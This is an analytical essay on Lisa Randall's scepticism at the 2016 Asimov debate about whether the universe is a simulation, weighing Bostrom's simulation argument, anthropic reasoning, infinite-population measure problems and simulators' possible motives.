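# Lisa Randall's scepticism at the 2016 Asimov debate "Is the Universe a Simulation?"

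## The 2016 debate and the argument it discussed

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we live in a computer simulation that someone created. It descends from an old philosophical puzzle about how anyone could tell that an evil genius was not deceiving them about the world, but the present discussion goes back to a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. On 5 April 2016 the American Museum of Natural History in New York devoted its annual Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate to the hypothesis. One of the five panellists, the Harvard physicist Lisa Randall, put the chance that it is true at "effectively zero". How strong her objections are depends on which argument for the hypothesis one considers, and the argument the panel discussed differed slightly from Bostrom's.

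### The panel and its estimates

The debate was the seventeenth in a series honouring the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, a friend of the American Museum of Natural History. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who directs the museum's Hayden Planetarium, moderated it. According to the museum's full transcript, *2016 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2016), he warned the audience at the start that "We're using the word debate loosely" and said they should think of themselves as eavesdropping on scientists in a side room at a conference. So nobody had a side to argue. The panellists answered Tyson's questions, interrupted one another and joked a good deal, and Randall made her objections in pieces, often while replying to something else.

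The *2016 Asimov Debate Program* (American Museum of Natural History, 2016) lists the panellists' posts and fields, and on stage Tyson had each of them explain what had drawn them to the subject. James Gates, a theoretical physicist at the University of Maryland, was partly responsible for the topic. At an earlier Asimov debate he had described finding error-correcting codes, like those web browsers use, in the equations he studied. Zohreh Davoudi, a nuclear physicist at MIT, simulates the forces between quarks, and with two colleagues she had asked what traces a universe computed in the same way might leave in cosmic rays. Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT, had written a book on why nature looks so mathematical, and he remarked that a character in a computer game who studied its world would find equally rigid rules. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind at New York University, saw the topic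 as a modern form of the question of how we know anything about the external world. The idea of living in a simulation did not alarm him, because he thinks a simulated world would be perfectly real.

Tyson told Randall that he had brought her on as a rationalist, because he needed "somebody who I knew was not going there". She replied that she had hardly decided to come, because she had only asked what the date was and the organisers had thanked her for agreeing. She said that the question interested her only to the extent that it could be tested, and that she was more curious about why so many people want the idea to be true.

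At the end, Tyson asked each panellist how likely it is that we are in a simulation. Davoudi declined to give a figure. Tegmark said 17 per cent, Gates 1 per cent, Randall "effectively zero" and Chalmers 42 per cent. Tyson thought that the likelihood "may be very high", because a species as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees could easily have made our world for its own entertainment. Scientific American's *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* reported that Tyson put the odds at 50-50, but that figure is not in the transcript. Sarah Lewin reported in *Is the Universe a Simulation?* (Space.com, 2016) that the panel's estimates were slightly higher than their guesses just before the debate.

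I would not lean on any of these numbers.

Tyson had asked for "Just a number", and nobody explained how they had reached theirs. Chalmers's answer of 42 drew a laugh, as had his earlier joke that we must be at level 42 of a stack of simulations. The spread of answers shows that the panel disagreed but not what they disagreed about, because two people can accept the same argument about simulations and still give very different numbers.

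### Two hypotheses and an argument

Chalmers cleared up part of the confusion on stage by defining a simulation as a computation that someone created for a purpose. The simulation hypothesis therefore implies the weaker computational hypothesis, that the universe is at bottom a computation, whether or not anyone made it.

Chalmers had already made this distinction in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003), which treats the two ideas as separate hypotheses. One is that a level of bits and algorithms lies underneath quarks and electrons, and the other is that beings outside physical space-time created it and everything in it. Some people hold one without the other. Edward Fredkin proposed that the universe is some sort of computer, which doesn't require a programmer. Anyone who believes that a God outside space-time made the world accepts a creator but need not believe that the universe is a computer.

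Much of the discussion at the museum concerned only the weaker claim, that nature computes. Tegmark's mathematical rules and Gates's codes would at best suggest this, and Gates said he was not sure anybody had programmed us. Chalmers told Davoudi that her kind of evidence would also be neutral on whether a simulator exists.

Bostrom's simulation argument, unlike both hypotheses, is a piece of reasoning. Its conclusion is that at least one of three claims is true, only one of which is that we are almost certainly simulated.

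### How Bostrom's argument works

The American Museum of Natural History's reading list for the evening, *The Very Real Questions About a Simulated Universe*, put Bostrom's paper first and credited it with starting the serious scientific debate. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, begins by conjecturing that our descendants, with enough computing power, could run ancestor simulations, which are detailed simulations of people like their own forebears. They could run so many that simulated beings with experiences like ours, which Chalmers calls sims, would far outnumber the original ones, or nonsims.

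The argument needs two assumptions. The first is that a simulated mind can be conscious. Bostrom takes this as given, though he grants that it is somewhat controversial. He needs to assume only that a computer would have experiences if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in fine enough detail, say synapse by synapse. He does not assume that behaving like a human would be enough.

The second assumption is that computing power will be ample. Bostrom calls a civilisation "posthuman" once it has most of the technology that physical law and the supply of materials and energy allow. His argument does not depend on whether that takes decades or hundreds of thousands of years. He estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations every second, so it could simulate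 that history using about a millionth of its capacity for one second. The estimate is this low because the simulation computes brains thoroughly but their surroundings only in as much detail as somebody observes. Bostrom says an error of several orders of magnitude would not much affect the argument.

The rest is counting. He uses four quantities:

- f_P is the fraction of civilisations at our level of technology that survive to reach the posthuman stage.
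- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor simulations, or that have at least some members with the interest and the means.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor simulations that an interested civilisation runs.
- f_sim is the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who are sims.

Bostrom states his formula without much explanation, but Chalmers reconstructs the reasoning in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, which accompany his book on virtual worlds. Let H be the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman. Each civilisation then contributes H nonsims on average. Each ancestor simulation contains another H people, and the average number of such simulations per civilisation is f_P × f_I × N_I, so each civilisation also contributes f_P × f_I × N_I × H sims. Divide the sims by the sims and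 nonsims together, and H cancels:

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

Suppose that one civilisation in ten reaches the posthuman stage (f_P = 0.1), that one in a hundred of those is interested in running ancestor simulations (f_I = 0.01), and that each interested civilisation runs a million (N_I = 1,000,000). The product is 1,000, so f_sim is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. About 999 in every 1,000 people with experiences like ours would then be simulated, even though few civilisations reach the posthuman stage and few of those run simulations.

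Now take someone who insists that f_sim is below 0.99. For that to hold, the product has to be below 99. If N_I is a million, f_P × f_I must come to less than about one in ten thousand, and two fractions cannot multiply to so little unless at least one of them is below one in a hundred. A million is also a timid figure, given what Bostrom says about planet-sized computers. The larger N_I is, the closer to zero one of the two fractions has to be. Hence his conclusion, that at least one of these is true:

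1. f_P ≈ 0: almost no civilisation at our level reaches the posthuman stage.
2. f_I ≈ 0: almost no posthuman civilisation is interested in running ancestor simulations.
3. f_sim ≈ 1: almost everyone with experiences like ours is a sim.

Extinction is the most natural reading of the first alternative, though collapse or permanent stagnation would also satisfy it. The third alternative is about a population, so concluding "I am almost certainly a sim" requires a further premise. This is the indifference principle, by which my credence that I am a sim should match the fraction of people like me who are sims.

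*A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) reports a bug in the formula and offers two repairs. H cancels only if civilisations that run simulations had, on average, as many people beforehand as civilisations that do not. Suppose there are only two civilisations. In one, 10^15 people live and die without ever reaching the posthuman stage. In the other, a billion people live before that stage, and their successors run a thousand ancestor simulations. The formula gives an f_sim of 0.998, but the true fraction is about 0.001. The first repair is to assume that the two kinds of civilisation do not differ so much in population. The argument still works if they differ by a factor of a million, and to exceed that, a civilisation with 20 billion people alive at a time would have to last some 100 million years without dying out or becoming posthuman. The second repair is to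 count only people who live at a point in history like ours, near the dawn of computing, which excludes the much larger later populations. Either repair restores the three-way conclusion.

No patch of this sort answers Chalmers's complaint that Bostrom divides his assumptions from his conclusion fairly arbitrarily. Bostrom treats conscious sims and ample computing power as assumptions, but he puts extinction and lack of interest in the conclusion. Someone who doubts that a computer could be conscious can avoid the third alternative just as well as someone who expects extinction. Chalmers calls any fact that would keep sims from outnumbering nonsims a sim blocker, and he prefers to conclude that either we are sims or there are sim blockers. That version seems better, and it is also more useful for sorting objections, since many of them are proposals for a sim blocker.

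### The version the panel heard

Bostrom does not argue that we are simulated. His 2003 paper recommends spreading one's credence roughly evenly over the three alternatives. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites a 2005 estimate in which Bostrom put the probability of the simulation hypothesis on the order of 20 per cent, close to Tegmark's estimate at the debate. Bostrom (2009), in *The Simulation Argument*, corrects a critic on this point and adds, "I believe that we are probably not simulated". Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but no number, and says that one can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis. Thomas, in *Simulation expectation*, likewise states that the simulation argument is not an argument for the claim that we are simulated.

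The audience heard a simpler version of Bostrom's argument. Tegmark told them that physics seems to allow enormous computers, and that if we do not wipe ourselves out, the vast majority of minds will very probably be inside such machines. He concluded that "if almost all minds are simulated, we're probably simulated." This version mentions extinction only briefly, as a condition, and omits the possibility that advanced civilisations lose interest in simulations. Tyson partly restored that possibility when he asked whether the point was that we are probably simulated if simulating universes becomes a pastime, and Tegmark called that a fair summary. The audience still heard only the third of Bostrom's three possible outcomes as a conclusion, with the other two treated as passing conditions rather than alternatives that might well be true.

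The panel then mostly discussed this stronger claim. Randall referred to Bostrom's argument as the one "that we're likely to be in a simulation", and Scientific American described it in much the same way. Chalmers came closest to the original argument late in the evening, when he said that the question becomes statistical if we have good reason to believe that many simulations exist.

Someone who thinks that no advanced civilisation would bother with ancestor simulations has an answer to Tegmark's version of the argument, but in Bostrom's version that person has chosen the second alternative. An estimate of "effectively zero" is also compatible with the simulation argument, provided the person giving it is willing to say which sim blocker they believe in. Randall objected that the probabilities have no well-defined meaning, that nobody able to run such simulations would have reason to simulate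 us, and that the question matters only where someone can test it.

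## Whether the probabilities are well defined

Randall made this objection twice. The first time, Tyson had asked whether the universes of a multiverse might be somebody's experiments, and she wanted to go back to Bostrom before answering. According to the American Museum of Natural History's transcript, she said that probabilities "are only useful when they have a well-defined meaning" and that they stop making sense when infinities enter. As an example, she said that going by numbers she is very likely to be Chinese, but she clearly isn't. Late in the evening she granted that we might be in a simulation, but thought any statistician would agree that the argument for it lacks well-defined probabilities.

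This objection combines two worries. The first is about moving from a head count to a belief about oneself, as in the nationality example. The second is that there may be no usable head count, because nobody knows the numbers or because they are infinite. Bostrom can answer the first worry fairly well but has more trouble with the second.

### Why Randall is not probably Chinese

The arithmetic in Randall's example is wrong. China had about a fifth of the world's people in 2016, so a person picked at random was probably not Chinese. She gets "very likely" only by counting just Chinese and Americans, about four in five of whom are Chinese. More importantly, she has a lifetime of evidence about her own nationality, and nobody thinks population figures should outweigh it.

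Bostrom doesn't think so either. His indifference principle matches my credence that I am a sim to x, the known fraction of sims among observers with human-type experiences, but only if I have no information suggesting that my own experiences are more likely, or less likely, than other people's to be simulated:

Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x

Cr stands for credence, and the upright bar means "given that". The condition about information excludes Randall's example. Bostrom's illustration is a stretch of junk DNA that x per cent of people carry and that has no visible effects. Until I have a gene test, I should be x per cent confident that I carry it, even though the carriers all have different lives and thoughts from mine. If Randall woke in the dark with no memory, knowing only that a fifth of the people in her position were Chinese, a credence of one fifth that she was Chinese would seem sensible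 too.

Her example is a stronger objection to the Doomsday argument, which is about how soon humanity will end. Bostrom says that argument requires us to reason as if we were chosen at random from everyone who will ever live, although we know that we live in the early twenty-first century. He says his own principle is much weaker, because it applies only to people who have no information about which group they belong to.

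Still, Randall's chance of being Chinese went from one fifth to four fifths when she changed the group she was comparing herself with, and the simulation argument depends on a similar choice. Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, complains that reasoning as if one were a random observer leaves the comparison group arbitrary. The *Online Appendices for Reality+* discuss an argument that ants aren't conscious. If they were, the great majority of conscious beings would be ants or something simpler, so perhaps we should be surprised not to be ants. Chalmers does not trust this reasoning, because it assumes that we should expect to be typical of conscious beings in general.

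His own version compares me only with beings whose experiences are identical to mine. He then extends the result to beings whose experiences are roughly like ours, on the grounds that the fraction of sims is the same in both groups. If it differed, he argues, something in my experience would have to be a clue to whether I am simulated, and he has already used any such clues in deciding who counts as like us. This is a reasonable way to choose the group, but it doesn't establish how many members the group has.

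### Evidence that a sim would lack

The philosopher Brian Weatherson attacked the principle in the year Bostrom published it. *Are You a Sim?* (2003) starts from a case much like Randall's. A perfectly rational woman called Rat may know that few people like spaghetti westerns and still be confident that she likes them. Weatherson accepts that Bostrom has excluded such cases, but he thinks the exclusion is harder to state than it looks.

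Suppose over 90 per cent of humanlike beings are sims. Last night Rat stubbed her toe while drinking vodka in a rocking chair and thinking about the simulation argument, and probably nobody else has had that experience. Weatherson invents the word "suman" for anyone who is either a human who had the experience or a sim who did not. Since almost nobody had it, nearly all sims are sumans, and so over 85 per cent of humanlike beings are sumans. Rat doesn't know whether she is a sim or whether she is a suman. If she applies indifference to both questions, she must be at least 75 per cent confident that she is both. But a sim is a suman only if she did not have the experience, and Rat knows that she had it.

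The obvious reply is that the toe is relevant to whether she is a suman but not to whether she is a sim. Weatherson asks why anyone should grant the second part. Some philosophers, known as externalists, hold that when I see a table, the table itself is part of my evidence. On the usual view of simulations, a sim with the same experience has no table in front of it, so it has different evidence, even though it can't tell. Most beings with my experiences could then be sims while most beings with my evidence are not. Weatherson concludes only that Rat breaks no rule of reasoning if she is confident of being human, not that she must be confident.

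Bostrom replied in 2005, addressing both externalism and artificial predicates such as "suman". In that reply and in his FAQ, he distinguishes his argument from the old puzzle about brains in vats, in which the sceptic starts from doubt and demands a reason to give it up. Bostrom instead grants that the world is much as we think it is, and argues that our beliefs about it, including those about future technology, give us grounds for revising some of them.

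This matters because new evidence can undermine my trust in what I seem to see. The *Online Appendices for Reality+* describe a case in which nine out of ten "zebras" in zoos are holograms that look exactly like zebras. I know this, and today I am looking at a real one. An externalist could say that the real zebra is part of my evidence, so I know what it is. Chalmers thinks I should still be 90 per cent confident that I am looking at a hologram, and that most externalists can agree. He mentions one philosopher, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, who might allow that I still know it is a zebra, but even she would call my belief unreasonable.

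The zebra reply seems convincing for a zoo visitor who knows what proportion of zebras are holograms, but nobody has told us what proportion of people are sims.

Philosophers disagree even when the proportion is known. In a thought experiment by Adam Elga, Dr Evil is about to destroy the Earth when its defenders make ten exact duplicates of him and announce that they will torture any duplicate who presses the button. Under an indifference principle, he should think he is ten times more likely to be a duplicate than the original, so he should not press it. Many philosophers think the original has reason to believe he is the original. Weatherson (2005) objects in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* that adopting an indifference principle normally means confusing risk with uncertainty. Risk involves known odds, as in roulette. When the odds are unknown, splitting credence evenly misrepresents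 uncertainty as knowledge of the odds.

This is close to Randall's point, and it is most persuasive when applied to the fraction of beings who are sims. Chalmers holds that my credence that I am a sim should equal the expected fraction of sims, which is the average of the possible fractions, weighted by how likely each one is. If someone gives a 20 per cent chance to a world in which 99.9 per cent of humanlike beings are sims, and an 80 per cent chance to a world with no sims, they should be about 20 per cent confident of being a sim. Almost all of that result comes from the original 20 per cent, which is a judgement about technology and motives that can't be obtained by counting. Thomas notes that Anthony Brueckner made this objection in 2008, when he called the probability that sims greatly outnumber nonsims inscrutable.

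This objection does not undermine Bostrom's three-way conclusion, because his formula relates fractions of civilisations and people and does not require anyone to know how likely those fractions are. Going further, to a figure such as Tegmark's 17 per cent, requires the missing probabilities.

### Infinite populations

Randall's remark about infinities comes from a problem in cosmology. Many cosmologists think the early universe went through inflation, a burst of extremely rapid expansion. Guth argues in *Eternal inflation and its implications* that, in nearly all versions of the theory, inflation always continues somewhere and produces an unlimited number of new regions, or "pocket universes". The fraction of them with any given property is then infinity divided by infinity, which Guth calls "a meaningless ratio".

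Guth explains the trouble with whole numbers. In the usual order, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, half of them are even: 500 of the first 1,000, and 5,000 of the first 10,000. Now write two odd numbers, then one even number, and keep going:

1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, …

Every number still appears exactly once, but one of the first three is even, two of the first six are, and 1,000 of the first 3,000 are, so the even numbers now make up a third. Neither answer is wrong, because the fraction of even numbers in an infinite collection is defined only for a chosen order of counting.

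Suppose there are infinitely many simulated people (sims) and infinitely many unsimulated people (nonsims). If I list 999 sims, then one nonsim, and repeat, sims make up 99.9 per cent of the list. If I list one sim, then 999 nonsims, and repeat, they make up 0.1 per cent. Both lists include everybody. Under the indifference principle, my credence that I am a sim should match the fraction of people who are sims, but here I could get almost any fraction by reordering the list.

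Tegmark agrees with Randall about this. In *How unitary cosmology generalizes thermodynamics and solves the inflationary entropy problem* (2011), he makes the same point about observers who feel just like you, and concludes that until someone solves this "measure problem", inflation strictly speaking makes no testable predictions. At the museum he praised her for raising it and called it arguably the biggest embarrassment in fundamental physics and cosmology. They disagreed about the cause. Tegmark blamed the assumption that space can go on stretching forever, which he wanted to question. According to the American Museum of Natural History's transcript, Randall answered that the number need not be infinite and could just as well be 10 to the 500. Tegmark said that one can calculate probabilities as long as the number is finite. When Tyson remarked that 10 to the 500 sounded like infinity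 to him, Randall replied that this was exactly the point.

Tegmark is right about the mathematics. If there are 10^500 people, the fraction who are sims is the same whatever order we count them in. Randall did not explain why such a large number would be as bad as infinity. Perhaps she meant that nobody could ever survey that many cases, so we could never find out the fraction. That would be a fair complaint about our ignorance, but the fraction would still exist, so the probability would still have a meaning.

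The *Online Appendices for Reality+* suggest using limiting proportions for an infinite population, and Bostrom describes a way of doing so. He picks a point in space and time, draws a sphere around it, and works out what fraction of the observations inside are of the kind that interests him. He then lets the sphere grow without end and finds the value the fraction approaches. To apply this to simulations, he centres the sphere on the computer that is ultimately running ours and lets it grow through the unsimulated universe that contains that computer.

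The repair assumes that the fraction settles to a value, that this value doesn't depend much on the starting point, and that distance is the right order in which to count. The indifference principle guarantees none of this. In an eternally inflating universe, the order of counting matters a great deal. Guth considers the natural-looking rule of counting everything that exists up to a given moment on a particular cosmic clock. The number of pocket universes grows by a factor of e^(10^37) every second, so nearly all of them are extremely young. Under this rule, there is almost certainly no civilisation in the visible universe even one second more advanced than ours. Guth takes this as a sign that the rule is wrong.

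Bostrom's best defence is that everyone needs such a rule. In a large enough universe, every possible observation occurs somewhere, so physicists can test a theory only if they can say which observations are typical. Randall can hardly hold the lack of an agreed rule against Bostrom without holding it against much of cosmology too. But this defence shows only that cosmology has the same problem, which is still unsolved.

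### The laws of the base universe

Tegmark had his own objection. If the argument convinces us that we are simulated, we can study the laws of our simulated world, find that they allow enormous computers full of simulated minds, and apply the argument again. We would then conclude that we are a simulation within a simulation. A third round would make us triply simulated, and so on all night, as he put it.

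This is uncomfortable but not contradictory. Someone at the third level is still in a simulation, and the levels have to stop somewhere if the unsimulated base universe has limited computing power. Harris makes this point, and Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, puts a bound on it. If every civilisation that runs simulations runs 1,000 of them, a simulation inside a simulation gets less than a millionth of the computing power that the base universe devotes to simulation. Deeper levels soon have too little to simulate anyone conscious. Bostrom expects that most civilisations would then be simulated but never run simulations of their own.

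Tegmark said the argument goes wrong because we need the laws of the base universe to work out which minds are most common. If we are sims, we have no access to those laws and have studied only the physics that the simulators gave us. So anyone who concludes from physics that we are probably sims undermines the evidence for that conclusion.

Bostrom answers that if we are in a simulation, the underlying reality evidently permits simulations and contains at least one, and the third of his alternatives is true. If we are not, we can take our evidence about computers at face value, and his original reasoning applies. Either way, at least one of the three alternatives is true.

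The answer works if the third alternative means that we are simulated, but less well if it means, as in his formula, that almost everyone with experiences like ours is a sim. If I am in a simulation, there is at least one, but there might be only one, in a universe full of people who are not simulated. This possibility doesn't help someone who hopes to show that we are not sims, because it assumes that we are.

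The *Online Appendices for Reality+* reply more directly that if our world can support simulations, then any world that contains ours can too. Chalmers concedes that Tegmark may have a point against one form of the argument, which moves from "we will create many sims" to "we are probably sims". Tegmark had given the audience roughly that form a minute earlier. Chalmers prefers to argue from what humanlike beings in general would do, wherever they live.

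### Where to start

Even with a finite population and trustworthy physics, one still has to decide how plausible the simulation hypothesis is before doing any counting. On stage, Chalmers described two opposing considerations. Occam's razor, the rule against adding unnecessary hypotheses, favours leaving out the simulator, because science can give us the equations without one. Bostrom's statistics support the simulation hypothesis if simulations turn out to be common. In that case the razor would lose some of its force, since we would already have accepted that simulators exist and would only have to ask whether we are in a simulation ourselves.

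David Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, tried to put both considerations into one calculation. He uses Bayesian reasoning, which gives each hypothesis a prior probability and then adjusts it according to how well the hypothesis predicts the evidence. He merges Bostrom's first two alternatives into the hypothesis that nobody ever runs such simulations and compares it with the hypothesis that somebody does, giving each a prior of one half. We would be certain to find ourselves in some reality under either hypothesis, so the fact that we do doesn't change the odds.

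If there are no simulations, we are certainly not in one. If there are N simulated realities and one base universe, the chance that ours is simulated is N/(N + 1). Putting the two together:

P(we are simulated) = ½ × N/(N + 1)

With one simulation, the probability that we are simulated is a quarter. With 999 it is 0.4995, and it stays below one half however large N becomes. Kipping also repeats the calculation using the fact that we have not yet made such simulations ourselves, and this barely changes the result. If we did make them, the hypothesis that nobody makes them would be ruled out, and by his calculation we would almost certainly be simulated.

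The result is less informative than it looks, because it comes almost entirely from the prior of one half. If I start 1 per cent confident that anyone runs such simulations, the same formula gives just under 1 per cent. Kipping concedes that equal priors may be too generous to such an elaborate hypothesis, and he said in Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* that by Occam's razor it should be disfavoured. In the same article Bostrom called the equal split "rather shaky". He said one could just as well give each of his three original alternatives a probability of one third, or divide up the possibilities in some other way and get any result one wished.

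Bostrom can consistently make this criticism, because his own principle concerns which observer one is, not which theory is true. But the criticism also casts doubt on his 2003 advice to spread one's credence roughly evenly over the three alternatives. In his FAQ he asks only that each alternative get some non-negligible probability, which is easier to defend.

Randall's own estimate is hard to reconcile with her objection. If the probability that we are simulated has no definite meaning, it can be neither high nor "effectively zero". Davoudi declined to give a number, which is the response that follows from Randall's argument. Randall was also less strict when an audience member asked about the existence of nothing. She replied that nothing is very unlikely because zero is just one point on the number line, but she gave no rule for weighting the line's infinitely many points.

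She could say instead that she starts with a very low credence that we are simulated, and that Bostrom's statistics give her no good reason to raise it. Weatherson would allow her to be that confident that we are not simulated, and Occam's razor might justify the low starting point. She used the razor that evening to defend dark matter against the suggestion that physicists have the laws of gravity wrong, but she never applied it to simulators. Without the razor, she needs some positive reason to think that sims like us are rare or non-existent, and doubts about whether the probabilities are well defined do not provide one.

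## Why anyone would simulate us

Randall offered a reason to think that sims like us are rare, which is that nobody able to make them would want to. She first criticised people who take the simulation hypothesis seriously. According to the American Museum of Natural History's transcript, she found "the egotism" of supposing that simulators would come up with us "kind of audacious and ridiculous". Late in the evening she turned to the simulators themselves, asking why they would choose us when there are so many things to simulate. Humans simulate processes, she said, "but we mostly are interested in ourselves", and "I don't know why this higher species would want to bother with us."

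Scientific American printed a condensed version of Randall's remarks that ends "would want to simulate us". It leaves out her mention of the many other things one could simulate and the processes that humans do simulate, so she sounds only puzzled. In the transcript, she outlines an argument that humans care mostly about humans, and a higher species would presumably care mostly about itself.

### Whether the idea is self-centred

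Gates agreed with Randall on this point. He said that she had "alluded to this very well", that many people think everything is about them, and that science teaches "it's not all about us".

Randall's charge fits some versions of the idea. Tegmark joked that we should live interesting lives so that the simulators don't get bored and shut us down, which assumes that they are watching us in particular. Bostrom's FAQ has an especially clear example. Its entry "What if one is Elon Musk?" suggests that exceptionally prominent people may have an extra reason to think they are simulated, because simulators might run partial simulations that feature only the figures they find most interesting, with everyone else as unconscious extras.

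The general argument is less vulnerable because it doesn't require simulators to single us out. Suppose advanced civilisations run a billion simulations and only one in a thousand contains beings with experiences like ours. That would still be a million simulations. The argument depends on whether sims like us outnumber nonsims like us, and simulations of other things don't affect that comparison.

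The same charge can be made against people who insist they are not simulated. If sims were the great majority, these people would be claiming a special position as some of the few originals. But this argument works only if sims are common, and Randall doubted that they are.

### By-products and pastimes

Tegmark replied to Randall that the simulators might not care about us. They might simulate "a bunch of physics", with us as a by-product. Randall said, "Yeah, it's in the realm of possibility", and Tyson added that we would have grown out of their Petri dish. Chalmers had already told a similar story, in which a child runs a million simulated universes overnight for a science experiment and exactly one produces conscious beings.

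This is a good answer to her question about motive, since someone could create us without knowing about us beforehand. It even fits her remark that humans simulate processes. Davoudi had described her own field in much the same way, saying that physicists put in the basic laws and watch what emerges.

But the by-product reply conflicts with how Bostrom gets his enormous numbers of sims. He assumes that simulators would save computing power by simulating brains in detail and the rest of the world only where somebody looks. Simulators who don't know we are here can't do that, and have to compute the physics everywhere. Bostrom himself calls simulating the entire universe down to the quantum level "obviously infeasible" unless someone discovers radically new physics. A base universe with different laws might allow it, but our own physics then gives no reason to expect many such simulations.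 The reply therefore shows that simulators indifferent to us could still have made us, but not that they would make enough sims to outnumber the nonsims.

Tyson suggested that we might be simulated for entertainment. He imagined a superior species whose toddlers compose symphonies and who find Stephen Hawking's ability to do astrophysics in his head merely amusing. This supports Randall's view at least as much as Tyson's, since a species that far ahead of us could find us dull. Bostrom also acknowledges that posthumans might regard recreation as an inefficient way of getting pleasure, since they could stimulate their brains' reward centres directly.

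### Simulators who are interested in themselves

Randall's claim that beings are mostly interested in themselves counts against her in the case Bostrom wrote about. His simulators run ancestor simulations, of people like their own forebears, so their interest in themselves is a motive to simulate people like us. Humans already put a lot of effort into genealogy, archaeology and historical fiction.

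Her objection is stronger against alien simulators, or against descendants who have changed so much that they no longer think of us as their past. Bostrom concedes in his FAQ that simulators might create people very unlike their own ancestors, and that we can estimate how likely this is only by speculating about motives. He says he concentrated on ancestor simulations because the method is more solid for them.

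Even descendants might lose interest gradually. The economist Robin Hanson puts this into a small model in *Fading Past Blocks Simulation Argument*. Population grows exponentially at a rate g, and a constant fraction a of it consists of simulated ancestors. The share of those simulations set t units of time in the past falls off as e^(−bgt). If b is greater than 1, interest in any given period fades faster than the population grows. Adding up all the future sims of people alive now, and dividing by the number of people actually alive now, gives:

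F = a × b / (b − 1)

If one person in a hundred is a simulated ancestor (a = 0.01) and b is 2, then F is 0.02, or two sims for every hundred real people of our time. Sims would outnumber those real people only if b were below about 1.01, which means interest would fade barely faster than the population grows. If b is 1 or less, the sum grows without limit and sims easily outnumber real people.

The result therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody knows. A smooth decline is also doubtful, because some periods still attract attention long after neighbouring ones have been forgotten, and the period in which a civilisation first built computers might be one of them. The model still improves on Randall's objection, because she spoke as if simulators either would or wouldn't bother with us, whereas the descendants in Hanson's model do bother, but not often enough.

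In *Are we so good to simulate*, Katja Grace makes a point close to Randall's remark about how many things there are to simulate. She argues that simulating history might take very little of an advanced civilisation's resources, but so would an astronomical number of other things, and with finite resources "only a few will be done". One commenter replied that a few would be enough, since there is only one of us to outnumber. That is right if most civilisations run such simulations. But if one civilisation in ten becomes posthuman and each of those runs only ten ancestor simulations, half of all people like us are simulated.

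### How rare the interest would have to be

Randall's objection amounts to Bostrom's second alternative, that the fraction of posthuman civilisations interested in running ancestor simulations is close to zero. Someone who raises this objection can accept the simulation argument and still reject the simulation hypothesis.

It is a demanding alternative to choose, because "close to zero" has to be very close. Suppose again that one civilisation in ten becomes posthuman (f_P = 0.1) and that each interested one runs a million ancestor simulations (N_I = 1,000,000). The fraction of people like us who are sims then depends on f_I as follows:

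| Interested posthuman civilisations (f_I) | f_P × f_I × N_I | People like us who are sims (f_sim) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 1% |

So Randall would need fewer than about one posthuman civilisation in ten million to take an interest for the fraction to fall below 1 per cent. If each interested civilisation ran a billion simulations, she would need fewer than about one in ten billion.

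Bostrom counts a civilisation as interested in simulating us if even a few members have the desire and the resources, so it can count as interested even if it finds us boring as a whole. He points out that plenty of people today would run such simulations if they could. For f_I, the fraction of interested civilisations, to be negligible, practically every advanced civilisation must develop in the same direction, so that its members either lose the desire or can't act on it. He thinks the loss of desire is possible, since posthumans might find many human wishes silly and have nothing left to learn from simulating us. But it would mean that posthuman societies contain no fairly wealthy, independent people with the full range of human desires and the freedom to act on them.

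Randall's question was why a higher species would want to bother with us. Bostrom needs only an occasional eccentric.

A low value of f_I is also different from a low credence that we are simulated. Imagine someone who is 99 per cent sure that no posthuman civilisation ever runs ancestor simulations, and who gives the remaining 1 per cent to the possibility that one in a hundred is interested. With the numbers above, they should expect the fraction of sims to be:

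0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.999 ≈ 0.01

If they apply Bostrom's indifference principle to each possibility and average the results, they should be about 1 per cent confident that they are a sim, almost entirely because of the small chance that they are wrong about motives. To get down to one in a million, they would have to be about 99.9999 per cent sure that nobody runs these simulations. Bostrom remarks in his FAQ that people often find it obvious which of his three alternatives is true but pick different ones, and that many if not all of these people are overconfident.

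### Reasons to refrain

Lack of interest is only one possible sim blocker, or fact that would keep sims from outnumbering nonsims. Chalmers, in *Précis of Reality+*, gives a list that is longer than Bostrom's pair:

- nonsims die out before they can make sims;
- nonsims choose not to make sims;
- intelligent sims are impossible;
- conscious sims are impossible;
- simulators avoid creating conscious sims;
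- sims need too much computing power.

Randall's objection falls under the possibility that advanced civilisations choose not to make sims. They might also run simulations but avoid making the sims conscious. For example, a civilisation might replay its history a million times with characters who behave like people but feel nothing. We couldn't be among them, since we do have experiences. Simulators might do this to save computing power, or because they think it wrong to create people who will suffer.

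The ethical reason is somewhat persuasive, because decent simulators would presumably not have made this world. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, argues that anyone with the power to create our world could probably have intervened to improve it, so tooth decay and the Holocaust suggest that the simulators are cruel or at best grossly irresponsible. He asks what kind of ethics review board would approve the experiment.

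Advanced civilisations might not all be decent enough to refrain from simulating us. Bostrom doubts that creating a human race is clearly immoral, since we tend to regard our own existence as valuable. He adds that even if every advanced civilisation came to think it wrong, each would also have to enforce a ban to prevent it. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2020) likewise argues that infrequent breaches of laws and taboos would be enough to make the fraction of sims non-negligible. On the figures in the table, half of all people like us would be sims if one posthuman civilisation in 100,000 had a breach on that scale.

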